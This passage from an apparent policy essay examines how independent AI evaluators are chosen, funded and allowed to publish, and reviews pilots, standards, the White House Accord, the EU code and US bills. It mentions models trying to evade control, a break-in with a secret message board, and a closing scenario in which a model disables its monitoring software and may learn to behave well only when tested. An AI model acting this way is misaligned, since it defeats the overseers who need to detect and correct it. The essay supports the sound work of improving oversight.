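Assigning AI evaluators would also be harder than assigning pollution auditors. Only a few groups can investigate whether a model is trying to evade control, and several of them already work with the same labs. Whoever assigns the evaluators also gains power. A government could use a list of approved evaluators to exclude groups it dislikes. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money for AI safety.

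### Repeating tests and registering them in advance

Repeat tests, or back-checks, can catch evaluators who distort their results. They suit AI evaluation better than long-range foresight because a second team can run the same test on the same model within days. If an evaluator falsifies one result, a random check of 20% of results, like Gujarat's, has a 20% chance of finding it. If it falsifies ten, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch an evaluator who falsifies results habitually, but would probably miss a single false result that clears a model for release. It would make sense to repeat every test that a release depends on and a sample of the rest.

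A repeat test also needs the original model, which METR lacked in its Hugging Face inquiry, so a rule on repeat tests would have to require labs to keep the tested version available. The second team needs the same access as the first, so the lab must trust one more group with its secrets.

Registering a list of planned tests before anyone knows the results helps prevent selective reporting. *PREP-Eval v1.0* sets out a protocol for AI evaluators to register a plan, then document and justify any changes to it. Registration already seems to help with drug trials. If LMArena had publicly registered each private version that Meta tested before Llama 4, readers would have known that the published score was the best of many.

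However, a lab that reads a detailed test plan could train its model to pass. Evaluators could instead publish the number and subjects of their tests and leave the questions sealed with a third party. Registration also works poorly for investigations, since METR couldn't have planned to find a secret message board. Evaluators should be free to report unexpected findings as long as they label them as unplanned.

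### Who may publish, and what readers learn about the money

A guaranteed right to publish stops a lab from suppressing an evaluator's results. The right has to cover conclusions as well as data. It also needs to limit how long the lab can review a draft, because otherwise the lab could block publication by never finishing its review. The contracts evaluators have accepted so far include part of such a right.

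Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, takes no payment for the work, though OpenAI pays for computing. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version of the report.

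The ban on publishing results about internal models matters more than the redactions. If Transluce found an internal model behaving like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, it could tell the committee but not the public. Transluce can tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, and will report which access requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research has already used this kind of clause. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that Apollo could publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, and Apollo did so less than three weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to tell whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it.

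Disclosing funding from the start is the easiest safeguard to adopt. It would have prevented much of the anger over FrontierMath, because contributors could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI. But disclosure doesn't make the work less biased, and readers may not know how much to discount it. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's experiment *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), people guessed how much money a jar of coins held, with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher figures, and the guessers didn't discount them enough. Disclosure is best treated as a supplement to the other rules.

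### Public evaluators

A public institute doesn't need fees from the labs, and it can keep secrets that a small nonprofit might struggle to protect. A law could also give it a right of access, which no private funder can do. The British and American institutes have mostly lacked that right, so, like METR, they depend to some extent on the labs' goodwill.

Government evaluators also depend on politicians, as changes of focus in 2025 showed. A multi-year budget, a governing board with members from several parties and a legal duty to publish would help protect them. None of these would be a complete defense, since Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment even though it had a bipartisan board.

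### What the safeguards cost

Strict rules can reduce access, because labs can refuse to take part while evaluations remain voluntary. That would be a serious loss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from more work inside labs, but the timing of the incident supports its argument. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between writing freely about a released model and writing under restrictions about something more dangerous.

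Rules against conflicts of interest can also exclude the people who know most. Many evaluators have worked at labs, and many labs would like to hire them. A two-year ban on moving in either direction would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would shrink a small field. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence. Even without outside pressure, an independent team can reach wrong conclusions if its tests are poor.

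Assignment, registration and repeat tests take time. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A lab that releases a new version every few weeks will not want to wait two months. Evaluators could apply the slower steps to how the lab trains and monitors its models, which changes less often, and run quick tests on each version.

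Some secrecy protects the public, because a report that explains how to get weapon instructions out of a model would help people who want to build weapons. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default. But according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the proposal lets evaluators withhold chemical, biological or hacking test data and ways around safeguards. An evaluator can usually state that a model gave dangerous help without printing the prompts. Trade secrets are harder to handle because the lab knows what is secret, and the evaluator often can't tell whether a request to withhold something is sincere. A cleared official who could read both the full and redacted versions might settle such disputes.

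### The evaluators' own standards

Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that wants outside audits of leading AI developers to become effective and universal. AVERI doesn't mainly test models itself.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from audits of a system over a limited time to continuous checks that should hold up even if somebody is trying to deceive the auditor. The first level roughly matches current practice, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute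 for independent AI safety audits*. The levels help a reader compare audits by depth, but even a deep audit needs rules about who picks the auditor.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as people "who would like to see more accountability." That may well be true, but METR now refuses donations from such employees. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026) adds that AVERI accepts free model credits from leading developers, but no cash.

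The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1 in December 2025. This standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist. The forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) asks every leading AI company to take in several evaluators, who should keep full editorial control and publish the terms of their access. The companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings. Goodfire's work at OpenAI might not meet these conditions.

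Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in a lab to his sister, is funded by the lab's investor, and gets a job offer from the lab during the evaluation. Longer disclosure forms would easily close these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that no standard evaluators write for themselves can stop a lab from rewarding a favorable report with future access. This problem is harder to fix, because only a rule that binds the lab could prevent it.

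### Laws, the accord and the bills

Six companies signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Each promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside assessment and a committee of its own board to receive the reports. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitment to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator." Each company chooses its own auditor or evaluator.

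The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. The four commitments are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and give them no public right to publish. The accord leaves open turning its steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has described its four embedded assessors as part of meeting the accord. Their terms give the public more than the accord requires.

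The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. If a model could cause large-scale harm, signatories agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate it in addition to their own staff. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access after release, and normally can't delay publication of those researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

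The second exception depends on how "qualified" is defined. If the definition is too strict, a company can more easily find nobody who meets it, and if it is too loose, the company can use a friendly consultant. The EU's AI Office invited experts to a workshop on this question, tentatively set for July (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Its report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, covers both skills and independence.

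California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in each new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. Legislators removed an earlier requirement for annual independent audits. Developers can cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their public documents, but must describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. The law also protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but doesn't clearly protect those who tell a private evaluator. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California now wants mandatory audits, though lawmakers are still learning what evaluators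 do.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals in Congress (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act) would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI labs. It is a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A lab couldn't choose these evaluators or withhold their pay, but the Commerce Department's interest in exports gives it a reason to go easy on American labs.

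| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Company | Company or donors, but never depending on the findings | Evaluator |
| White House Accord | Company | Company | No stated right for the evaluator |
| EU code of practice | Company, from qualified outsiders | Company or the evaluator's funders | Evaluator, within limits on confidential material |
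| California's SB 53 | Company, if it uses one | Company or the evaluator's funders | Company must disclose the evaluator's role |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government | Government, presumably | Depends on the final text |

In four of the five, the company still chooses. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says its member firms use outside assessments "where appropriate," so the companies decide when that is. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A lab that hires a lenient auditor could point to the audit when a regulator or court asks whether it was careful.

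### One unwelcome result, three arrangements

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model and finds that the model switched off its monitoring software in 24 of 200 attempts (12%). The evaluator finishes on March 1, 2027, and the lab plans to release the model on March 29. The evaluator is equally skilled and honest in all three cases below.

| Who learns | Lab-paid confidential contract | Pooled fund, assigned evaluator | Government institute |
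|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's safety team | March 1 | March 1 | March 1 |
| Someone outside the lab and the evaluator | Nobody, unless the lab agrees | Fund's staff, March 1 | Officials, within days |
| Lab's directors | Next committee meeting | Next committee meeting | Next committee meeting, or sooner if officials call |
| Public | When the lab chooses, if ever | April 12 at the latest | When the institute publishes |

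Under the confidential contract, the lab might delay the release, fix the problem and describe the finding in full. OpenAI has approved unflattering reports before. But the lab could also retrain the model, get 3 failures in 200 on a second test, and publish only that result. Although the figure would be accurate, readers would not know about the first test, or that the retraining might have taught the model to behave well only when it recognized the test. Other labs whose models have the same fault would not learn about it. The evaluator would know all of this, but the contract would bar it from telling anyone.

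Suppose a pooled fund pays the evaluator and requires registration, a repeat of 20% of the attempts by a second team, and publication delays of no more than 30 business days, the limit in the EU code. The second team repeats 40 attempts. If the true failure rate is 12%, the second team has less than a 1% chance of seeing no failures, so neither the lab nor a careless evaluator could easily pass off the model as safe. The lab can ask for the removal of trade secrets, but it can't cut the evaluator's pay. However, the 30 business days end on April 12, two weeks after the release, so customers would start using the model without the warning. The fund could fix this by requiring publication on the day of release if that comes first.

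The government institute would probably be the fastest way to reach someone with the power to stop the release. Officials could ask the lab to wait, and a law requiring approval before release, like the MONITOR Act, would let them block it. The institute might withhold the method the model used, for good security reasons. But a minister who wanted to announce the lab's new data center in April might also want the finding withheld, and the public could not tell whether security or the announcement was the reason. A legal duty to publish the 12% figure by the release date, without the method, would prevent officials from withholding the finding for either reason.
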